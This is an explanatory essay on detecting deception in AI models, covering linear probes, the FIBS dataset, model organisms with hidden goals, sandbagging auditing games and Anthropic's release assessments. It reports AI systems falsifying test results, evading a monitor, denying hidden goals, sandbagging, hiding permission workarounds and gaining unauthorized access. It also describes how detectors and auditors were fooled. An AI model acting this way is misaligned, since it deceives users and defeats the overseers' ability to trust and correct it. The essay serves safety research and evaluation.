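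Testing is a much better substitute for causal knowledge when measuring false alarms than when measuring missed harm. An operator has a constant supply of harmless traffic and can measure the false positive rate whenever the model changes. Measuring recall requires harmful examples, which are rare, and the most important attacks may be ones nobody has seen yet. Operators also may not know when attackers have changed their methods, so it is hard to decide when to test again. Evidence that the monitored state is necessary for the harm on many different kinds of prompt would give some reason to expect the monitor to catch a new attack, but it would not rule out a redundant route that the attack could use instead.

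The hypothesis is wrong about the kind of evidence monitoring requires. An operator needs to know the monitor's recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use, measured on traffic like that in deployment and measured again after each update. Causal evidence can't replace these measurements, because a component can be causally sufficient for a harm and still miss most cases of it, while a probe with no causal role can catch nearly all of them. People disagree about whether good test results can replace causal evidence in general, but a monitor has the advantage that it can be one of several safeguards. If it fails on a new attack, the model may still refuse, and a reviewer may still notice the harm in some other way.

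## Detecting that a given statement is deceptive

People can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, so they can label examples to train and test a monitor. Deception is harder to label. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed when two failed, the report may be a lie, a mistake or a habit that training rewarded.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about an outcome. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires both an intention to deceive and behaviour that promotes a belief the model considers false. Calling the agent's report strategic deception could therefore involve three separate claims.

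| Claim about the report | Evidence that could establish it | What a probe can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | The test log | Nothing directly, since the model may be mistaken |
| The model represents it as false | Signs that the model read the log and acted on it | A reading of that representation, if the probe is accurate in cases where the model's belief is known |
| The model made it to create a false belief | Tests of whether the report changes when it could not fool anyone or would bring no benefit | At most a signal that tends to accompany such intentions |

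A statement is a knowing falsehood if the model represents it as false. If the agent misread the log and thought the tests had failed, reporting that they passed would be a knowing falsehood even if they had passed. An agent can also deceive without stating a falsehood, for example by deleting the two failing tests and then reporting that every remaining test passed.

To test whether an agent intends to deceive, a researcher can rerun it with one change, such as a note that the user will repeat the tests. False reports made in order to be believed should then become rarer, whereas habitual ones would probably persist. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A probe's reading from a single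 run cannot replace this comparison, because the comparison tests what the model would do in other circumstances.

### Three problems with labels

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its body shape. An opossum that plays dead gives a conditioned response to a threat. A bluffing poker player uses tactical deception, which depends on what the opponent will believe.

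The scale also applies to AI. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably producing a conditioned response. A model that does badly on a test because it has worked out that a low score will get it deployed is using tactical deception. Smith and colleagues focus on this kind because developers can often measure and correct simpler kinds from behaviour alone, whereas a strategic deceiver may evade behavioural tests.

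A learned reflex can look like a strategy. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but confirming this would take further investigation.

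Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether the classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also narrated its posture and facial expression, as if writing a novel. It may therefore have been playing a character, as an actor does when speaking false lines, without trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

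A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one context and assume that it still holds that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, even though Gemini would contradict it in other contexts.

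These problems are worse for language models than for animals. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's statements are also its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, no other behavior shows which statement it believes.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the label problem and find them all useful but incomplete. One is to detect knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, since falsehoods are easier to produce in an experiment. But the same problems remain: a model can give a false answer by reflex, it is unclear whether lines in a story count as falsehoods, and a prompt can still change the model's belief.

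Researchers could also label statements using the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear. However, if the model deceives the user without writing down its intent, this method labels the statement as honest. The method also cannot show whether a detector recognizes deception or only words about deception. Future models may not write out such plans.

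Fine-tuning gives researchers more control, because they can create a "model organism", a model trained to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal that it denies. But training that changes what a model says may not change what it believes, so they still have to verify that it holds the intended belief. This is easier if the belief affects other behaviour. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may use feminine forms when translating her words into French, while denying that it knows her gender.

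Researchers who study agents carrying out tasks can compare what the agents say with what they do, but they also have more possible explanations for the agents' behaviour to consider. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody could confirm this without labelled cases of strategic deception.

### Detecting instructed lies

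Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on situations unlike those in training, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The training data contrasted honest and deceptive instructions. Logistic regression worked best. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

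Those figures depend on disputed labels. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and lies to its boss. Smith and colleagues cite this as a case where role-play and deception are hard to separate. The figures also depend on how the threshold was set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set it using the scores of single tokens instead of averages over whole replies. Correcting this lowered recall at a 1 percent false positive rate from 96 to 73.2 percent on the role-play data.

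A high AUROC may also come from clues in the text. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified reports by Gemini agents, but only 18.9 percent of the falsified cases were caught at a 1 percent false positive rate. The probe was on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had read the transcripts, so it detects signs of falsification in the transcript, as a human reviewer might, and not Gemini's beliefs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

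Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested that harder situation. They trained 13 model organisms to hide a behaviour or belief, such as deliberately making mistakes in mathematics or assuming that the user was male. They kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. For some organisms, they also checked that the belief affected other tasks. A version of the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie. It fell to 0.52 on the model organisms, barely better than chance.

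The researchers' own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought revealed. They note that proving a model is lying already requires some way to detect the lie, so their tests leave out lies that no existing method can find.

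### FIBS and knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied training data and larger probes. They set aside intention and tried to detect knowing falsehoods. If $S$ is the set of statements in a model's final reply and $C$ is everything before the reply, including any reasoning, the reply contains a knowing falsehood when

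$$\exists\, s \in S:\ \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C),$$

that is, when the model $M$ believes that at least one of the statements is false. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model says it in a neutral version of the context, without the pressure that would be expected to make it say the opposite.
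3. The model has been through training in which it could do well only by internalizing it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if anyone can identify it from the transcript, as with the first kind of evidence, and introspective if identifying it requires knowledge of the particular model. These criteria reduce the label problem but don't remove it, because a model may overlook evidence in its context, removing the pressure may also change the model's belief, and training may produce a reflex rather than a knowing falsehood.

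The FIBS dataset (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, and half of the transcripts contain falsehoods. About three quarters start from an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. Others come from deception games, prompts that pressure a model to lie, and conversations in which the assistant has already behaved badly. All the falsehoods in the training data are contextual or contradict well-known facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong.

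They compared four kinds of probe, all reading six layers of the model. For Qwen3.5-397B, the table gives each probe's size and its accuracy on FIBS examples held out from training.

| Probe | How it works | Learned numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Fits a linear classifier to each layer at the last token and averages the scores | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | Does the same with small neural networks | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
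| EFC | Uses the average activations over the last question and reply, and how they vary together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Uses a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The AUROCs for the two ensembles are averages over their single-layer probes.

To judge a new reply, the researchers usually add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and score both possible answers:

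$$\text{contrast} = \text{score}(\text{"Yes"}) - \text{score}(\text{"No"}).$$

If the original reply was a lie, "Yes" is also false and "No" is true, so the contrast should be high. If the reply was honest, the contrast should be low. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

### The same denial from two models

One test compares two model organisms that both deny having a hidden goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. Only one has the goal, so its denial is a lie and the other's is honest. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. The axial probe reached an AUROC of 99.5 percent, with 94 percent recall at a 3 percent false positive rate.

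Activations add nothing for an ideal monitor that already has the text if they all come from one known model. Here they can add information because the two models have different weights. The probe's training data contained no hidden-goal denials, so it could not simply have learned to recognize the Bird Labs model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested each of eight organisms separately, comparing its lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have.

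| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, denial alone | AUROC, after an example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs to business customers | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Avoids answers that could increase animal suffering | 0.935 | 0.977 |
| Gives excessive praise to Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 0.987 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.904 | 0.959 |
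| Assumes the user is male | 0.830 | 0.876 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.806 | 0.927 |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.626 | 0.927 |

The seven organisms other than Bird Labs come from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on their organisms. The axial probe's median was 0.94 in a similar comparison where it had access to the chain of thought, which mentioned the hidden goal. Without the chain of thought, as in the table, its median on the same seven was still about 0.90. The earlier result was therefore lower because the detectors were limited, not because the activations lacked the information.

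The cause of the improvement is less clear. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 on these organisms, depending on the layer, so the probe's design explains much of the improvement. The two studies also used different training data, questions and honest examples. The axial probe did slightly worse than the earlier one on the mathematics organism.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the mathematics organism may not believe it has a hidden goal until it has just acted on it. The right-hand column of the table supports this, and a separate tool for interpreting activations also did worst on this organism. But this explanation makes the test circular again, because if a low score can mean the label is wrong, the same example cannot also be used to measure how often the probe misses a lie.

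The Bird Labs organism's beliefs may depend heavily on its prompt. When its system prompt described the user as a free customer, the same probe had an AUROC of 75 percent for denials of the goal and caught only 2 percent of them at a 2 percent false positive rate. Training had kept the model's behaviour towards free customers close to that of the original model, so it may not have believed that it had the goal under that prompt.

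A much simpler baseline measured how much more likely the model was to answer "No" than "Yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the axial probe. Much of the information was therefore available from the model's output probabilities. Training a model to keep denying deception when questioned might suppress this signal more easily than the internal representation, but the experiment did not test that.

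Two further tests used lies that the researchers had not trained into the models. In one, they found questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pointed to a different answer. In the other, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model in the political test, every probe had an AUROC of at least 98 percent. But the researchers kept only answers that another model had classified as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81 to 92 percent of the answers from each Qwen model. The probes may do worse on the excluded, more ambiguous answers.

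### Truth probes that invert

A probe that reads truth accurately from an honest model may score below 0.5 on a deceptive one. Jayabahu showed that the choice of training examples can cause this, so the low score does not establish that the deceptive model has stopped representing the truth.

In his experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

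| User | True bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally examples, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these examples, where the model is expected to comply and tell the truth, could be reading either. On the rival examples they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must satisfy

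$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

An AUROC of 0.01 for truth is therefore the same result as 0.99 for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards on this game until it lied to every rival. On every trial, he changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 so that the probe couldn't simply recognize an output symbol. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally examples had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival examples. Training the probe on both kinds of example, labeled with the true bit, gave an AUROC of 1.000, so the truth was still readable.

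Training a new probe for every condition can be just as misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes trained separately on the ally examples for each prompt had AUROCs for truth ranging from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival examples. A fixed probe, trained under one reference prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the prompt with the largest gap, both probes classified new ally examples perfectly, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

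Training the probe on mixed contexts fixed the readout, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe might have been reading a copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the bit, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and perfect in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely.

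A probe that reads the truth cannot detect a lie by itself, because someone must also compare the truth with the model's answer. The probe's direction also did not control the answer, since adding it to the always-lying model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. FIBS avoids the ambiguity in much the same way as mixed contexts do. The statement "Yes, I answered accurately" is true after an honest reply but a lie after a false one, so a probe cannot do well on those examples by reading only the word "Yes" or only the honesty of the earlier reply.

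### Many directions for deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) investigated how many directions in a model's activations carry information about deception. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probes did no better than chance for the smallest models and were more than 90 percent accurate for the best.

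They then used iterative nullspace projection, which ablates the direction a probe reads and trains a new probe on what is left. They repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

A detector that reads one direction is therefore far from a complete account of where the information is. After ablating that direction, another probe could still find plenty. But 100 directions do not imply 100 mechanisms of deception. Suppose deception shifts two numbers by 1 each, and the second is noisier, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. The best linear probe gives the second number a quarter of the weight it gives the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves a shift of about 0.73 at right angles to it, so a second probe can still do better than chance, although deception caused only one shift.

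The directions also distinguish between arguments that the researchers had requested. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception. Their result is stronger evidence that models represent wrong arguments redundantly than that models have many separate ways to deceive.

### Completeness or recall

Redundancy helps a detector, because it can use any direction that reliably accompanies a lie. The danger is a kind of lie that leaves no trace in the direction it reads. If $w_k$ is the share of lies that belong to kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the detector's recall for that kind, then

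$$\text{overall recall} = \sum_k w_k\,r_k.$$

A detector that catches 95 percent of lies of the kinds its developers tested, but none of an untested kind that makes up a fifth of all lies, has an overall recall of 76 percent. If a deceptive model can choose how to lie, the detector's lowest recall on any kind of lie (the lowest $r_k$) matters more than the average.

An alarm is worth taking seriously if the detector's false positive rate is low enough, even without a complete account of deception. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the detector may miss some kinds of lie entirely. Suppose 1 percent of a model's statements are lies, and the detector has a recall of 94 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent. A statement that raises no alarm then has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being a lie. If the model's lies are all of a kind the detector never catches, the chance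 is still about 1 in 100.

Detecting a single deceptive statement therefore requires recall across the kinds of deception that matter, not completeness. A complete account of how a model deceives would help to show that no kind had been missed, but a detector could catch every kind without one. It would only need a signal that is always present when the model knowingly says something false. Such a signal is necessary in the predictive sense, and it could be a by-product that does not cause the lie.

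Researchers don't yet know whether one signal covers every kind of deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play discovered attacks often without any component that represents them, because each one emerges separately from its search. If deception emerges from a model in the same way, probes trained on known lies may miss new ones.

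There is some evidence of such variety. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 on average, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), SAE features labelled as deception did not prevent clear cases of strategic lying, but the automatic labels may have been poor, or the lies may have come from computations spread over many features. The best evidence against such variety is FIBS, in which probes trained on contextual falsehoods also detected many introspective ones.

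If the coding agent internally represents its report as false, someone deciding whether to believe the report has enough reason to check the tests, even without proof that the agent meant to mislead. Intention matters more when the developer decides what to do about the agent, since a bad habit and a plan to mislead call for different responses. To tell these apart, the developer would need to vary what the agent stood to gain and what the user already knew, and see whether the false reports changed.

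## Concluding that a model has no hidden deceptive mechanism

A developer who wants to trust a whole model, for example to let it run other software unsupervised, needs to do more than check individual statements. The model may be honest in every test and still contain a mechanism that leads it to deceive people in some other situation. To rule this out, the developer needs an absence claim, a claim that the model does not contain a given mechanism. A search of the model's internals directly supports only the weaker claim that the searchers found no such mechanism.

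### From "we found none" to "there is none"

Three premises connect the two statements:

1. The search covered every place in the model where the mechanism could be.
2. The tools would have recognized the mechanism if they had come across it.
3. The mechanism was active on at least some of the inputs that the searchers used.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. The first failed for the attribution graph of the scrambled prompt, where error nodes hid whatever led to the refusal. The second failed for Jayabahu's truth probes, which were accurate on honest answers but classified lies as truths. The third would fail if someone searched the insecure-code model using only prompts that gave the year as 2023. A search that examines only the weights doesn't need the third premise, but its tools must then identify a mechanism without running it.

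The first premise can fail even in a search of ordinary text. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan missed a fourth because the automated search that chose the transcripts had overlooked some in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

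Finding all four known incidents again is only a weak check on the larger search. The four were not independent, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. Even if they had been, finding all four would show with 95 percent confidence only that the search finds at least 47 percent of such incidents.

### How much a clean search is worth

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and $r$ the probability that the search finds it if it does. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

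$$P(\text{mechanism} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 10 percent, so that 100 out of 1,000 similar models contain the mechanism. A search with $r = 0.3$ finds 30 of them and misses 70. It finds nothing in the other 970 models, and 70 of those, or 7.2 percent, have the mechanism.

| $r$ | Remaining probability, starting from 10% | Remaining probability, starting from 50% |
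|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 1.0% |

If a search has probability $r$ of finding a deceptive mechanism that exists, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by $1-r$. A search that usually misses therefore lowers the odds only slightly, however long it took. How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the model will be allowed to do. A 1 percent chance of a deceptive mechanism may be tolerable in a program that suggests recipes, but not in one that maintains the software for monitoring other models.

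False alarms also affect what a clean result means. If the search flags a harmless model with probability $f$, a clean result multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

When $r$ and $f$ are equal, the search provides no information. When $f$ is larger than $r$, a clean result raises the probability of a deceptive mechanism. With $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.8$, for example, the probability rises from 10 to 22 percent.

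### Why the chance of finding a mechanism is usually unknown

The three premises correspond to three factors in $r$:

$$r = P(\text{covered}) \times P(\text{active} \mid \text{covered}) \times P(\text{recognized} \mid \text{covered and active}).$$

If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, then $r$ is 0.36, and a search that finds nothing lowers a 10 percent probability to 6.6 percent. Covering the whole model would raise $r$ only to 0.4, because the mechanism would still be inactive half the time and the tools would miss it in a fifth of the remaining cases.

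The share of the model's computation that researchers have examined is an unreliable estimate of $r$, because it can be far too high or too low. A tool that explains 90 percent of the computation cannot find a mechanism that lies entirely in the other 10 percent, and a search that reads 1 percent of the activations could find a mechanism every time if the mechanism always left a recognizable signal there. The share examined would equal even the first factor only if the mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere. This is a poor assumption for deception, since a mechanism that rarely runs leaves few examples for a tool such as an SAE to learn from.

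Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. The table illustrates the possible error. A developer who assumes that $r$ is 0.9 because the tools explain 90 percent of the computation will put the remaining probability at 1.1 percent. If $r$ is really 0.3, the correct figure is more than six times as high.

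Running several searches helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Two independent searches with $r = 0.9$ together miss 1 percent of mechanisms, so if neither finds anything, a 10 percent prior probability of a hidden mechanism falls to 0.11 percent. If both searches miss the same mechanisms, for instance because neither used the input that activates them, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 1.1 percent, where the first search left it.

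Measuring $r$ directly would require a collection of models known to contain hidden deceptive mechanisms, and no such collection exists for mechanisms that arose on their own. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on published alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

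Researchers can instead plant a mechanism in a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. To show with 95 percent confidence that $r$ is at least 0.9, the auditors would have to find the mechanism in 29 out of 29 independent models. For 0.99, they would need 299 out of 299. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of mechanism that researchers know how to plant.

### Auditing games

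Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit errors in the systems that score replies during training, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams uncovered it, using methods that included SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed to find it without access to the weights or the training data. The result is some evidence of how much access auditors need, but since all the teams studied the same model, it can't be used to estimate how often they would find other mechanisms.

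Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including harmless models designed to look suspicious. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model appears safe to release. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless.

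The red team created sandbagging by password-locking, or training a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a trigger. Supplying the trigger proves that the capability is still there. In a trial game with five simple models, two of them sandbagging, the blue team caught one sandbagger, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless model. For the final game, the red team made five harder models. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each one was sandbagging, before and after it was allowed to train the models.

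| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours in the first phase, the blue team was right about one model in five. The only model it considered fit to deploy was Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. A clean result from this search was therefore worse than no search, as in the example where false alarms outnumber correct ones. The team's success with Oak was partly luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak on a set of reasoning tasks, where Oak was not sandbagging, than on the hacking challenges, where it was.

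In the second phase, which allowed another 80 person-hours, the blue team correctly caught Cedar and cleared Maple but wrongly cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues note that the rules probably led the blue team to exaggerate its confidence, since winning required it to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every sandbagger and at 50 percent or less for every harmless model.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to match the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B. It made the mistakes a weaker model really makes, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The blue team made the opposite error with Yew, which was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, they expected more from it and took its ordinary failures to be deliberate.

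After the game, the two teams worked together to find out which methods could have succeeded.

| Method | During the game | After the answers were known |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models | Changes in prompted scores did not separate sandbaggers from the rest |
| Deception probes | Gave high scores to Cedar on many tasks, but also reacted to double negatives | A broader baseline would have removed a false signal for Maple; the probes still failed on Oak |
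| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Exposed Cedar, but also improved Baobab by 10 points on one test | Would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points |
| Training on a different task | Helped with Cedar but not Oak | Had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score |
| Probes trained on instructed sandbagging | Not tried | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Not tried | Raised scores slightly more on sandbagged tasks, but unreliably |
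| SAE features | Not tried | Found suspicious features in both sandbaggers, with a risk of false alarms |

The deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to use them. The team had checked that the probes worked on held-out examples and that their scores rose when models were told to underperform, but it could not tell whether they were measuring the right thing in Cedar. Auditors have little reason to let a probe overrule what they see in the transcripts when they don't know its recall or false positive rate.

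The SAE features had a similar problem. Features for hedging and programming errors were among the most active in the sandbagging models. But in the original model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the same tests was labelled as explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request. No test contained a refusal. An auditor who did not know which models were sandbagging could easily have counted this feature as evidence of sandbagging.

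Training on a single correct answer brought out every sandbagging model's full performance on the task it was trained on. This made sandbagging easier to remove than to detect, because a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether the model that improved was harmless or deceptive. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, but caution that a more strategic model might perform well whenever it recognized training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. In Oak's case, training on one task already did not always affect performance on another.

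The game does not give a usable value of $r$. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees. Across the trial game and the first phase of the final game, the blue team flagged two of four sandbaggers. Even if the two games had been identical, that result would be compatible with any $r$ from about 7 to 93 percent.

The planted mechanisms may also be harder or easier to detect than natural ones. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about it in text an auditor could read. A model that planned its own sandbagging might reveal more in its chain of thought, or it might actively resist attempts to draw out its abilities. Cedar may not have represented itself as underperforming, which would make its sandbagging harder for a deception probe to recognize. It helped the auditors that the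 mechanisms were active in the tests they were investigating and that the rules forbade the red team to train models specifically to evade probes.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use internal evidence in release decisions, mostly to supplement behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools for investigating particular behaviours. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's assessment of the model relied mainly on automated audits, reports from trial use and a review of the training data.

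One of its experiments addressed the third premise. If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, a deceptive mechanism could be inactive while researchers look for it. Anthropic's researchers therefore inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated several evaluations, including automated audits and tests for deception, sycophancy and harmful actions by agents.

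If a model misbehaves more after researchers suppress its representations of being tested, the ordinary tests may have understated the danger. The increase could also be a side effect of steering, so researchers need to compare it with the effect of equally strong steering along unrelated directions. If behaviour stays the same, either the model did not depend on recognizing the test or another component still carried that information. Boxo and colleagues found signs of deception along many directions, so suppressing a few representations may not remove all awareness of being tested.

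METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, along with other material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity ($r$) of the alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

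METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence against a mechanism that is often active, but much weaker evidence against one that is active only when a rare opportunity arises, since that may never happen in a few weeks of ordinary use. A developer also cannot have this evidence when first deciding whether to release a model.

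Early results suggested that Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before using a model broadly inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in April, also includes a longer section on its internals. Researchers monitored activations at scale on training transcripts, and studied features related to "transgressive" actions and how later training affected such actions. They also examined cases in which the model hid that it had worked around its permissions or had access to the correct answer to a task.

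The researchers tried to measure how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without mentioning it, and again inhibited the relevant representations. They made a similar check for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded during training. These analyses can show that a reassuring transcript is misleading, which behavioural tests alone may miss. But explaining known cover-ups does not show how often the same tools would find a mechanism that nobody suspected. Monitoring selected features also covers only the concepts researchers chose to track.

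Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Evidence from the model's internals did not determine the decision. Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far by essentially every available measure, but also riskier than earlier ones, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The company cautioned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

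Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out an absence claim explicitly. It states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers, and gives four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely | Prior probability |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely | Prior probability |
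| The particular training that these models received was somewhat unlikely to produce it | Prior probability |
| It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment | The search and its $r$ |

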